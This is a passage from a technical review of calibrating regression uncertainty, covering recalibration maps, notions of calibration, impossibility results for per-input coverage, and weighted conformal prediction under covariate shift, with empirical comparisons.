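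They also tested this on 50,000 simulated points whose noise standard deviation varied between 0.1 and 1. Each forecast got a random standard deviation between 1 and 10 instead of a learned one. Kuleshov's map, fitted on 6,000 further points, brought the calibration curve almost onto the diagonal, but the predicted and true standard deviations remained uncorrelated. An object detector with untrained uncertainty outputs gave the same result.

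Levi and colleagues proposed a different definition, which compares predicted variances with squared errors:

E[(μ(X) − Y)² | σ²(X) = s²] = s² for every predicted variance s².

Random variances fail this condition, which the ENCE measures. But a model that predicts a variance of 2.125 everywhere in the example with quiet and noisy inputs satisfies it, because 2.125 is the average of 0.25 and 4. Levi and colleagues recognised that a constant variance can pass, and recommended also reporting how much the predicted standard deviations vary. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) adds that a model can satisfy the condition while always predicting a mean of zero. It proposes conditioning on the predicted mean as well as the variance, which means binning the test points by both.

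The objection applies more to the definition of calibration than to the algorithm. When the object detector had learned its uncertainties, Kuleshov's map lowered the ENCE for all four box coordinates. For the vertical position, the map reduced it from 25.4% to 3.9%, while a single scaling factor reduced it to 4.7%. The single factor did better for width and height.

### How far sharpness answers the objection

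Kuleshov and colleagues asked for sharpness as well as calibration, and pointed out that a forecast can be calibrated while ignoring the input. Zelikman, Healy and colleagues (2020) therefore replied in *CRUDE* that Levi's criticism neglects the distinction between sharpness and calibration.

The reply works in Levi's Cauchy example, where the 90% intervals extend 5.0 on either side of zero on average, three times as far as the correct ±1.64. It also works for a model that confuses the quiet and noisy inputs, predicting a standard deviation of 2 where the noise is 0.5 and 0.5 where it is 2. After recalibration, this reversed model has 90% intervals of ±10.3 at quiet inputs and ±2.56 at noisy ones. It has the same coverage in each half as the constant model, but its intervals are 2.5 times as wide on average.

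The reply fails for the absurd forecast of Pion and Vazquez described earlier, whose mean ranges over the whole real line although the true function is constant. This forecast is exactly as sharp as the one always centred on the true value, and better calibrated on average, so maximising sharpness subject to calibration would mean choosing it. Yet its 90% interval always contains the true value when x lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and never contains it for any other x.

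Even among sensible forecasts, the sharpest isn't always the correct one. In the example with two noise levels, the narrowest intervals with 90% average coverage are ±1.08 at quiet inputs and ±2.75 at noisy ones. They are 7% narrower on average than the correct intervals, but they cover 97% of quiet outcomes and only 83% of noisy ones. Extra coverage requires less added width at quiet inputs, so minimising the average width raises coverage there and lowers it at noisy inputs. A proper score such as the CRPS ranks the correct forecasts first in all these examples, but a single average score doesn't show where the other forecasts fail.

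Zelikman and colleagues also report that Kuleshov's method makes forecasts less sharp than their own method does. With Gaussian processes, they found this on ten of twelve datasets, and on a housing dataset the average spread was 0.91 for Kuleshov's method and 0.53 for theirs. However, their method uses the empirical distribution of the standardised errors, and Kuleshov's map in effect does the same for normal forecasts, so the difference must come from the implementation. Zelikman and colleagues note that overconfident models often lack an invertible calibration curve. The rounding of extreme PIT values mentioned earlier can cause this. Zelikman's method would also give ±2.56 everywhere in the example above, because it assumes that the standardised errors have the same distribution at every input.

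### Stronger notions of calibration

Conditional calibration is the strictest requirement:

P(F_X(Y) ≤ p | X = x) = p for every level p and every input x.

For continuous forecasts, this holds only if F_x is the true distribution of the outcome at x. Weaker notions average over sets of inputs and differ in which sets they use.

Group calibration requires PIT values to be uniform within each of a set of groups chosen in advance, such as the patients of each hospital or the low-noise and high-noise inputs. The groups may overlap, in which case the requirement is often called multicalibration.

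Distribution calibration groups inputs by their forecast. In the definition of Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*,

P(Y ≤ y | F_X = F) = F(y) for every outcome y and every forecast F.

For example, across all days when the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the observed temperatures must follow that distribution. Statisticians call the same property auto-calibration.

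Threshold calibration, proposed by Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, requires less:

P(F_X(Y) ≤ p | F_X(y₀) ≤ α) = p for every level p, cutoff y₀ and probability α.

Conditional calibration implies all the others. Distribution calibration implies threshold calibration, because whether F_X(y₀) is at most α depends only on the forecast. Threshold calibration in turn implies probabilistic calibration, because setting α = 1 includes every input. None of the reverse implications holds. Group calibration implies probabilistic calibration if every input belongs to exactly one group, but in general it neither implies distribution calibration nor follows from it.

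The table applies these definitions to the recalibrated constant model and the recalibrated reversed model.

| Notion | PIT values must be uniform among | Constant model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic calibration | all inputs together | passes | passes |
| Threshold calibration | inputs with F_x(y₀) ≤ α | passes | fails |
| Distribution calibration | inputs with the same forecast | passes | fails |
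| Group calibration, quiet and noisy | inputs in each group | fails | fails |
| Conditional calibration | repeated outcomes at one input | fails | fails |

The constant model satisfies even distribution calibration, because its single forecast matches the overall distribution of outcomes. Resin and colleagues call this property auto-calibration and describe it as the strongest notion of calibration that respects Dawid's principle of judging a forecaster only by forecasts and outcomes. Detecting the constant model's errors therefore requires a check that also uses the inputs.

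Sahoo and colleagues chose their definition with decisions in mind. Suppose outcomes above 3 cause damage, and a user takes precautions wherever the forecast probability of damage exceeds 10%. After recalibration, the reversed model gives a probability of 18% at quiet inputs and 3.3% at noisy ones. The user therefore takes precautions only at quiet inputs, where outcomes above 3 almost never occur. At noisy inputs, the user expects damage in 3.3% of cases, but it occurs in 6.7%.

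Sahoo and colleagues call the difference between predicted and actual average loss the reliability gap. They consider choices between two actions where the loss depends only on the action and on whether the outcome exceeds a cutoff, and where the user decides by comparing the forecast probability with a limit. They prove that the gap is zero for all such decisions exactly when the forecasts are threshold calibrated. This result covers only average losses. For example, the constant model predicts damage in 3.3% of cases at every input, which is correct overall but half the true rate at noisy inputs.

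### The hierarchy from regression to classification

Resin and colleagues (2026) update a hierarchy of calibration notions that Gneiting and Resin published in 2023, and connect it with the notions used for classifiers. Between auto-calibration and uniform PIT values they place conditions that involve only one feature of the forecast at a time. Some of the names are confusing:

- Threshold calibration here means P(Y ≤ t | F_X(t)) = F_X(t) for every t, which differs from Sahoo and colleagues' condition. On days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of staying below 20 °C, the temperature must stay below it 30% of the time.
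- Quantile calibration here means that, among cases with the same predicted quantile at level α, a share α of outcomes lies at or below it. In machine learning, the same term usually means probabilistic calibration.
- Marginal calibration requires only that P(Y ≤ t) equals the average of F_X(t) over all forecasts.

For continuous forecasts, auto-calibration implies both threshold and quantile calibration. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, and quantile calibration implies probabilistic calibration. Neither marginal nor probabilistic calibration implies the other. For example, a forecast that consists of a few random draws from the true distribution is marginally calibrated, but its PIT values are not uniform.

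Most of these differences disappear for binary outcomes, where probabilistic calibration (with ties broken at random) is equivalent to auto-calibration. Uniform PIT values therefore guarantee much more for a binary classifier than for a regression model, which explains why a definition modelled on classification is so weak in regression.

The stronger notions are also harder to check. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check in regression, and the intermediate notions require many separate diagrams. Calibration at a single input is even harder to check. Pion and Vazquez note that a Gaussian process gives positive density to every range of values away from its training points, so one value of f(x) can't refute the forecast at x. For a noise-free function, coverage at each input is either 0 or 100%.

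Checking calibration within groups is the practical compromise, but splitting 1,000 test points into ten equal groups leaves only 100 in each. If each group is tested at the 5% level, even a correct model fails in at least one group about 40% of the time, so the limits must be wider to account for the number of groups.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for any data distribution, but Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can give the same guarantee at each input with useful intervals. Suppose that a method computes its intervals from n independent data points and guarantees at least 90% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. If the inputs vary continuously, the expected length of its intervals is infinite at almost every input.

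The reason is that a finite dataset contains no information about a small enough region. If a region around x contains one in a million inputs, a dataset of 1,000 points has only a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Suppose a second world is identical except that all outcomes in this region are a million units higher. The two worlds almost always produce the same data, so the method must give almost the same intervals in both. Because the method guarantees 90% coverage at x in the second world too, its interval there must usually include values a million units away, even in the first world. The same argument works for any distance, so the interval's expected length has no limit.

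Barber and colleagues (2021) showed that relaxing the goal has limited benefit. Suppose a method must guarantee 90% coverage in every group that contains at least 5% of the inputs. Ordinary conformal intervals with 99.5% average coverage achieve this, because even if all their misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 0.5/5 = 10% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for all distributions can do substantially better.

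A useful correction that varies with the input must therefore either apply only to a limited list of groups or assume something about the data, for example that the errors change smoothly with x.

### Separate maps for groups

If the user knows which inputs are quiet and which are noisy, fitting Kuleshov's map separately in each group solves the problem. The intervals become ±0.82 and ±3.29, and the conformal version keeps its guarantee within each group. Fitting separately requires more data, since ten groups need 1,000 calibration points in total for the accuracy that one group gets from 100.

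Sahoo and colleagues' algorithm finds the groups itself:

1. Find the cutoff y₀ and probability α for which the forecasts violate threshold calibration most.
2. Divide the inputs into those with F_x(y₀) ≤ α and the rest.
3. Fit a separate isotonic map in each part and apply it.
4. Repeat with the new forecasts until the largest violation is below a chosen tolerance ε.

They prove that this takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds, because every round brings the forecasts closer to the true distributions. With finite data, however, the guarantee covers only the calibration set, and each split leaves fewer points for each map. In tests that included lengths of hospital stays, the algorithm reduced the reliability gap more than the other methods did, with similar or lower decision losses.

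### Corrections that depend on the forecast

Song and colleagues let the map change smoothly with the predicted mean and standard deviation. They use a family of maps with three parameters,

R(q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a ln q + b ln(1 − q) − c)), with a, b ≥ 0,

which leaves the forecast unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. Values of a and b below 1 widen the forecast, and a positive c moves it down. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, for instance, the old 5% level becomes 19%, so the old 90% interval becomes a 63% interval.

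Each combination of predicted mean and standard deviation usually occurs only once in the calibration data, and one outcome can't determine three parameters. Song and colleagues therefore treat the parameters as functions of the predicted mean and standard deviation and give them a joint Gaussian process prior, so that outcomes from similar forecasts help estimate each forecast's parameters. They fit the model by variational inference with inducing points. The corrected forecast has a proper density, but the method works only for normal forecasts.

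Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, replace this Gaussian process with a small neural network that can take any kind of forecast. They describe each forecast by its nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. The network takes these quantiles and a level τ, and predicts the τ quantile of the outcome. Its training loss is the check score, which is τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above the predicted quantile q and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise. This score is lowest on average when q is the true quantile. They hold out 15% of the training data for this step, up to 500 points.

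The table shows average check scores on test data (lower is better) for some of their 24 combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Kuleshov's map | Song's method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, yacht | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| Linear regression, bank | 17.4 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Linear regression, wine | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
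| Ensemble, mpg | 3.55 | 5.20 | 3.93 | 3.53 |
| Ensemble, boston | 3.82 | 5.49 | 3.91 | 3.62 |

The neural network scored better than Kuleshov's map in 21 of the 24 cases. The paper states that it was never worse, but its table shows two exceptions, one of which is linear regression on the wine data. The largest gain was on the yacht data, where the mean absolute error fell from 6.17 to 0.90. The network must have learned a curved relation between the linear prediction and the outcome, which in effect made it a second regression model, so this gain has little to do with calibration in the narrow sense.

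Kuleshov and Deshpande prove that if the network learns the distribution of outcomes given the forecast well enough, the calibration error tends to zero and the average loss becomes no worse than the original model's. They add that sharpness will probably still get worse. With a limited calibration set, the network may not learn the distribution well enough for the result to hold.

Neither method can improve the constant model, because its predictions give the network or the Gaussian process no way to tell inputs with little noise from inputs with a lot. The same limit applies to an SVGP with nearly constant variance, unless the size of its errors depends on its predicted mean.

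### Corrections that depend on the input

Regressing the PIT values on x removes this limit. Define the local calibration curve

G(p | x) = P(F_X(Y) ≤ p | X = x).

If F_x is continuous and strictly increasing, the true distribution of the outcome at x is G(F_x(y) | x). In the example with two noise levels, G maps the model's 5% level to 0.05% at low-noise inputs and 21% at high-noise ones, which gives correct intervals at both. Plotting G at each input also shows whether the model's predictive distribution there is biased, has the wrong width or has the wrong tails.

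Cal-PIT, or LADaR in its more general form, estimates G with a classifier. For many levels p, it records whether each calibration point's PIT value is at most p, and trains the classifier to predict this from p and x. The predicted probability must increase with p so that the corrected forecast remains a valid distribution. The method makes few assumptions about the shape of the errors, but it requires many calibration points near every input of interest.

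Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, quantify the problem for rare outcomes. A simple local frequency estimate needs several calibration points that are both close to x and in the tail. If G is twice differentiable in x and constant factors are ignored, an estimate from 1,000 calibration points needs a tail probability well above 1% with two input variables and well above 14% with ten.

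Their remedy is to assume a shape for G at each input,

G(p | x) = 1 − (1 − p^a(x))^b(x),

known as the Kumaraswamy distribution, and to learn only how a and b depend on x. In their simulation, they first fitted a and b to the 15 nearest neighbours of each calibration point, and then trained a boosted-tree regression to predict these values from x. All nearby PIT values now help to determine the tail, including those in the middle of the distribution.

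They tested this with two input variables, outcomes from a skewed distribution whose spread changed with x, and normal forecasts with a fixed variance of 1. With 25 to 100 calibration points, the parametric shape gave smaller average errors over 25 repetitions than the unrestricted version. The advantage was greatest for the smallest calibration sets and in the upper tail. The motivating application is 24-hour forecasts of hurricane intensity, where sudden strengthening is rare and dangerous.

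The assumed shape introduces an error that more data can't remove. For instance, the only symmetric curve in the family is the one that changes nothing, so the method can't exactly correct a forecast that is merely too narrow. The error may be small in practice. At the noisy inputs of the earlier example, choosing a = 0.25 and b = 0.36 reproduces the true curve to within about 1.5 percentage points. With thousands of calibration points and few input variables, the unrestricted version is the safer choice. Both versions need calibration data near x, so they are unreliable for test inputs in regions that the calibration set hardly covers.

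### Corrections for particular outcomes

Some users care most about particular outcomes, such as floods or negative electricity prices. Checking only the PIT values from cases where these outcomes occurred would make even correct forecasts fail. If the forecast is always normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, every day above 23 °C has a PIT value above 0.93.

Wessel and Allen avoid this by also restricting the forecast. For outcomes in an interval from a to b, they use the conditional forecast

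(F_x(y) − F_x(a)) / (F_x(b) − F_x(a)),

and require its PIT values to be uniform among the cases whose outcomes fell between a and b. The average predicted probability of the interval must also match how often outcomes fall in it. Distribution calibration implies both conditions, but probabilistic calibration does not.

Their correction, outcome-conditional recalibration, has three steps:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into intervals, and fit Kuleshov's map separately to the conditional forecasts in each.
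2. Multiply the forecast probability of each interval by a constant, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Choose the constants so that the average probabilities match the observed frequencies.
3. Join the corrected pieces into a single continuous distribution.

The correction needs only the forecasts and outcomes, but each interval must contain enough calibration outcomes. In tests with five intervals on benchmark datasets of 768 to 45,730 points, the correction had the lowest calibration error within the intervals for every dataset and both types of model. Its overall calibration was slightly worse than with Kuleshov's map, but applying that map afterwards removed the disadvantage.

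The electricity forecasts mentioned earlier show what the overall calibration error can hide. Prices were negative in only 1.9% of hours. The table gives the calibration error for all prices and for negative prices, with the average CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour.

| Correction | Error, all prices | Error, negative prices | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.061 | 2.65 |
| Kuleshov's map | 0.0008 | 0.064 | 2.67 |
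| Neural network on forecast quantiles | 0.0006 | 0.129 | 2.78 |
| Outcome-conditional | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 2.70 |

The uncorrected forecasts overstated the severity of negative prices. Kuleshov's map left this error in place, and the neural network doubled it, although distribution calibration would in theory have removed it. Outcome-conditional recalibration almost eliminated the error but raised the CRPS to about 2% above that of the uncorrected forecasts. Wessel and Allen refitted the corrections every week on the previous 182 days. At the average rate, such a window contains only about 80 hours with negative prices, many probably on the same days, so the map for negative prices is fitted to very little independent data.

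## Recalibration when test inputs come from a different distribution

Kuleshov's map averages the model's local errors, weighted by how often each input occurs in the calibration set. Users often apply the map to data in which inputs occur in different proportions, for example when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital calibrated on younger patients. Errors that cancelled out in the calibration set may not cancel out in the new data. The simplest case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of y given x stays the same.

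### The condition for transfer

Let G_x(u) = P(F_x(Y) ≤ u | X = x) be the local calibration curve from the previous section, the chance that the PIT value at input x is at most u. With unlimited calibration data, the map is the average of these curves over the calibration inputs, R(u) = E[G_X(u)]. Let the density ratio w(x) be the density of x among the new inputs divided by its density among the calibration inputs. Where w(x) = 3, inputs like x are three times as common among the new inputs as among the calibration inputs. Any average over the new inputs equals an average over the calibration inputs with weights w(X), and these weights average 1.

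Now fix a level p, and let u = R⁻¹(p) be the raw level that R sends to p. A new outcome lies at or below the corrected p quantile with probability E[w(X) G_X(u)], which should equal p. Since p = E[G_X(u)] and E[w(X)] = 1,

error at level p = E[w(X) G_X(u)] − E[w(X)] E[G_X(u)] = Cov(w(X), G_X(u)),

where the covariance is taken over the calibration inputs. The same formula gives the error in the coverage of an interval if its coverage at X replaces G_X(u). The methods in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) rest on estimates of these two ingredients, the density ratio and the coverage error at each input.

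The covariance is zero for every possible w only if G_x(u) is the same at almost every calibration input. The map then transfers to any new mix of these inputs, as in the earlier example with heavy-tailed noise. If the miscalibration varies between inputs, a shift does harm only when it is related to that variation. In the example with quiet and noisy inputs, raising the share of noisy inputs from 50% to 80% lowers the coverage of the recalibrated 90% intervals to 84%. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) therefore recommends calibration at individual inputs as protection against covariate shift.

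A shift towards inputs with less noisy outcomes makes the intervals too wide instead. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates outcomes with mean zero and standard deviation 1 + x, and calibrates a single interval on 500 inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The resulting 90% interval is ±2.51. It covers 94.6% of outcomes on new inputs from a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which favours small x, where ±2.13 would be enough for 90%.

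### The total variation bound

The covariance is the difference between the average of G_X(u) over the new inputs and its average over the calibration inputs. Because G_X(u) lies between 0 and 1, this difference can't exceed the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. Wang and Goel (2026) note in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that this distance equals E[max(w(X) − 1, 0)]. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) uses the same bound for the coverage of intervals.

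The bound holds for every model, so it is often loose. In the simulation above, the distance between the uniform and the Beta distribution is 0.41, but coverage changed by only 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying the distance by the range of the local coverage gives a tighter bound. The interval ±2.51 covers 99% of outcomes at x = 0 and 79% at x = 1, so the limit becomes 8 points. In practice the distance is unknown, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without the two densities.

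### When y given x changes

If the distribution of y given x changes as well, the local curve at x becomes some other curve G*_x. The error at level p is then

Cov(w(X), G_X(u)) + E[w(X) (G*_X(u) − G_X(u))].

The second term can be large even if the inputs have not shifted. Suppose a sensor drifts so that every outcome is one predictive standard deviation higher relative to the forecast than before. A calibrated 90% interval then covers 74% of outcomes, although w(x) = 1 everywhere and the total variation distance between the input distributions is zero. Comparing the inputs therefore can't reveal the problem, and reweighting them can't fix it. A bound still exists, but it requires the distance between the joint distributions of x and y, as in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022).

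### Gaussian processes far from their data

Pion and Vazquez define the calibration of a Gaussian process relative to a stated distribution of inputs, so a model can be well calibrated for one distribution and poorly calibrated for another. Distance from the training data is a particular concern because the predictive variance is mostly σ² near many training points but, under the usual kernels, a² + σ² far from them. Calibration inputs near the training data therefore mostly test the hyperparameter σ², but the map fitted to them also rescales intervals far from the data, which depend on a² as well.

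Suppose that all calibration inputs lie near the training data, where the model's intervals are twice as wide as they should be. The recalibration map then halves every interval, including those far from the training data. If those distant intervals were already correct, the 90% interval there shrinks from ±1.64 to ±0.82 true standard deviations, and its coverage falls from 90% to 59%. If the intervals near the data are instead half as wide as they should be, the map doubles every interval, and the correct 90% intervals far away become twice as wide as necessary and cover 99.9% of outcomes. The table shows two more cases.

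| Raw intervals near the data | Raw intervals far away | 90% coverage far away, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice too wide | Right | 90% | 59% |
| Half the right width | Right | 90% | 99.9% |
| Right | Half the right width | 59% | 59% |
| Twice too wide | Twice too wide | 99.9% | 90% |

A small correction can do only a little damage. In Allison and colleagues' tests, the SVGPs' intervals needed narrowing by at most 7%. If 90% intervals had the correct coverage far from the data, narrowing them by that much would lower their coverage there to about 87%.

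More calibration data of the same kind would not help. Take a model that has learned a noise variance of 0.20 where the true value is 0.05, and a correct kernel variance of 1. Near the data, where v(x) is negligible, its intervals are twice too wide. Far away, its predictive variance is 1.20 against a true value of 1.05, which is nearly right. Two corrections fit the calibration data equally well:

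- Multiplying every variance by ¼ gives 0.05 near the data and 0.30 far away, where the 90% interval then covers 62%.
- Subtracting 0.15 from every variance gives 0.05 near the data and 1.05 far away, where coverage is 90%.

Outcomes near the training data cannot distinguish between these corrections, so choosing the second requires assuming that the error lies in the noise variance. Capone and colleagues show a similar divergence in a one-dimensional example. Most of the methods they compared rescale the original variance, while theirs can change the length-scale. All the intervals aim at 99% coverage, but far from the data, theirs widen less.

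In one benchmark, good results on the training range did not show which kernel would extrapolate well. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared a squared exponential kernel with the kernel that did best on held-out training data, often a Matérn kernel. It tested their 95% intervals on inputs outside the training range. For a ship's gas turbine at speeds above those in the training data, the squared exponential kernel's intervals covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the whole range of the target. The selected Matérn kernels' intervals covered 80% of outcomes, and only 54% after conformal recalibration. For the heating load of buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, selecting the kernel on held-out data raised coverage from 8% to 48% without recalibration,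 and from 25% to 72% with it.

Coker and Doshi-Velez tried three ways to make a learned kernel more reliable outside the training distribution. They found some evidence that it helps to learn the smoothness more flexibly and to replace the Gaussian process with a heavier-tailed Student t process, but no such evidence for transforming the inputs with a neural network. The first two methods change the prior, which determines the forecasts far from the data.

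### Weighted conformal prediction

If the new inputs overlap with the calibration inputs, one can remove the covariance by reweighting. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction in this way. The split version for coverage level c has four steps:

1. Compute the score of each calibration point, such as |r_t|, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
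2. Give each calibration point the weight w(x_t) and the new input the weight w(x), and divide all these weights by their sum.
3. Let q be the smallest score for which the calibration points with scores up to q have a total weight of at least c. If even all of them together fall short of c, q is infinite.
4. Predict the interval m(x) ± q s(x).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary method with its T + 1 correction. If w is the true density ratio and the distribution of y given x is unchanged, coverage is at least c on average over calibration sets and new inputs.

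The same weights work for Kuleshov's map. One replaces the share of PIT values at or below u with their share of the total weight,

R_w(u) = Σ_t w(x_t) 1{z_t ≤ u} / Σ_t w(x_t).

As the calibration set grows, this converges to E[w(X) G_X(u)], the distribution function of the PIT values on the new inputs. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to whole conformal predictive distributions.

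The density ratio is rarely known, but estimating it requires only inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues label the calibration inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input x probability π(x) of being new, then π(x)/(1 − π(x)) is proportional to the estimated density ratio, and the constant cancels when the weights are divided by their sum.

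They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated 90% intervals on another quarter, and resampled the remaining half to shift the distributions of two inputs.

| Intervals | Test inputs | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Not shifted | 90.2% |
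| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weights from logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weights from random forests | Shifted | 91.0% |

The problem suited the method because logistic regression had exactly the right form for this shift. The random forest sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to a point coming from the test distribution, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

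### The effective sample and the need for overlap

Weighting makes the result depend more on some calibration points than on others. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

(Σ_t w(x_t))² / Σ_t w(x_t)²,

which equals T if all the weights are equal. In the simulation with the Beta distribution, 500 calibration points have an effective size of about 275. The standard deviation of the coverage between calibration sets then rises from about 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. In the wing-noise experiment, coverage varied more with weighting than without it, and Tibshirani and colleagues reproduced the extra variation by running the unweighted method on a calibration set of the effective size.

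A very large ratio in one region need not greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that use the largest ratio treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. But since the ratios average 1, the region contains only about one in 2,000 calibration inputs, and the effective sample size is about 83% of the original.

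A 90% interval is infinite if the weight of the new input exceeds one ninth of the total weight of the calibration points. If a region contains new inputs but no calibration inputs, the density ratio there is infinite and so is every interval. A coverage guarantee requires infinite intervals there, because the calibration outcomes give no information about the size of the errors in that region. Estimating the ratio with a classifier can hide this problem, because the classifier returns a finite weight even where there is no overlap.

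Wang and Goel show that weighting can do badly even when the shift is small. Suppose that 5% of new inputs fall in a region that contains one in a million calibration inputs. The total variation distance is 0.05, so an unweighted interval loses at most 5 percentage points of coverage. But the density ratio in the region is about 50,000. If one of 1,000 calibration points falls there, its weight is about fifty times the combined weight of the other 999.

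Their remedy is to cap every weight at B when estimating the density ratio, estimate the removed weight, E[max(w(X) − B, 0)], and raise the nominal level to compensate. In the example, a cap of B = 20 removes 5% of the weight, so one would set the nominal level to about 95% to guarantee 90% coverage. The intervals are wider than necessary if errors in the region are no larger than usual.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) avoids estimating one particular density ratio by constructing intervals that keep their coverage under every shift whose ratio belongs to a chosen family of functions. In the formula above, the covariance between the ratio and the local coverage is then zero for every ratio in the family. Larger families require more calibration data, and the extreme case, coverage at every input, is impossible. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate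 Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) handles a single shift, but it solves a regularised regression problem instead of estimating the density ratio, which is hard to do with many input variables.

### Experiments with partial overlap and with none

The best-known early study of calibration under shift, by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), tested classifiers on artificially corrupted data. Lawal and colleagues studied regression, testing 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under a random split and two kinds of shift. Under the soft shift, the test inputs were concentrated at one end of a variable such as air temperature but still overlapped with the training inputs. Under the hard shift, the test conditions were nearly or entirely absent from the training data. For example, the test concrete was older than any training specimen. The table gives the average coverage of nominal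 95% intervals before and after recalibration. For each dataset, the "worst group" is the group of similar test cases with the lowest coverage.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Gaussian process, conformal | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% |
| Boosted quantile trees, conformal | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
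| Boosted quantile trees, weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of answered cases |

Recalibration helped on average in every column, although the recalibrated models had 20% less training data. It brought the Gaussian process's coverage almost to the nominal level under the soft shift, but closed only a fifth of the gap to that level under the hard shift. The hard-shift average also combines errors in opposite directions. The recalibrated Gaussian process's intervals covered every outcome for old concrete, but only 32% of outcomes for the resistance of yacht hulls at speeds above the training range.

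The weighted method kept its coverage by giving infinite intervals. On the five datasets where the hard shift meant extrapolation, it did so for 98% of cases. On the concrete dataset, 3% of cases received finite intervals, and coverage among them was only 67%, so a finite interval is not necessarily reliable. Under the soft shift, between 26% and 76% of intervals were infinite on the three datasets with an effective sample size below 40, and at most 1% were on the other four. Better estimates of the density ratio would not have helped. On the six datasets where the exact ratio was available, using it raised the share of infinite intervals from 26% to 28%.

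The coverage losses can be even larger when the new data come from another source. *SteelAgent* (2026) calibrates 90% conformal intervals for the tensile strength of steel. The intervals covered 91.0% of outcomes on a random split, but 37.6% when the test data came from a source that was absent from training. Their average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals in all the tests, so it did not indicate the drop in coverage.

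Coverage can also vary by region. In *Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift*, Adjei, Abotsi and colleagues (2026) predicted fine-particle pollution at 404 monitoring stations in Africa, holding out whole stations for testing. Their 90% intervals covered between 89.8% and 91.2% of outcomes in North, West and Southern Africa, 82.1% in Central Africa and 65.3% in East Africa. Humidity and the height of the lowest atmospheric layer were distributed differently in East Africa, which may explain its low coverage, but a different relation between weather and pollution could also be responsible. A shortage of stations does not explain it, since East Africa had 97 and North Africa only 48. The reported interval widths vary more between regions than one would expect from a constant-width method, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

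Recalibration can also make forecasts worse. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, predicted molecular energies with ensembles of ten neural networks. One set of models was trained only on accurate energies, and the other was pretrained on approximate energies that take less computation. They fitted an isotonic map from predicted variance to squared error on 1,000 held-out configurations, and tested it on familiar conditions, on unseen molecules and on configurations with higher energies. The table gives a version of the ENCE that compares variances instead of standard deviations.

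| Test data | No pretraining, before | After | Pretraining, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same molecules, low energies | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Unseen molecules | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Same molecules, high energies | 1.64 | 6.42 | 2.97 | 8.11 |

The map at least halved the error under familiar conditions, had mixed effects on unseen molecules, and roughly tripled or quadrupled the error at high energies. Tolloso and colleagues attribute the last result to the map being constant beyond the largest variance in the calibration data. The models had predicted larger variances for the high-energy configurations, though not large enough, and the map reduced them. Kuleshov's map would not have this particular fault, because it multiplies the predictive standard deviation, so the recalibrated intervals still widen as that standard deviation grows.

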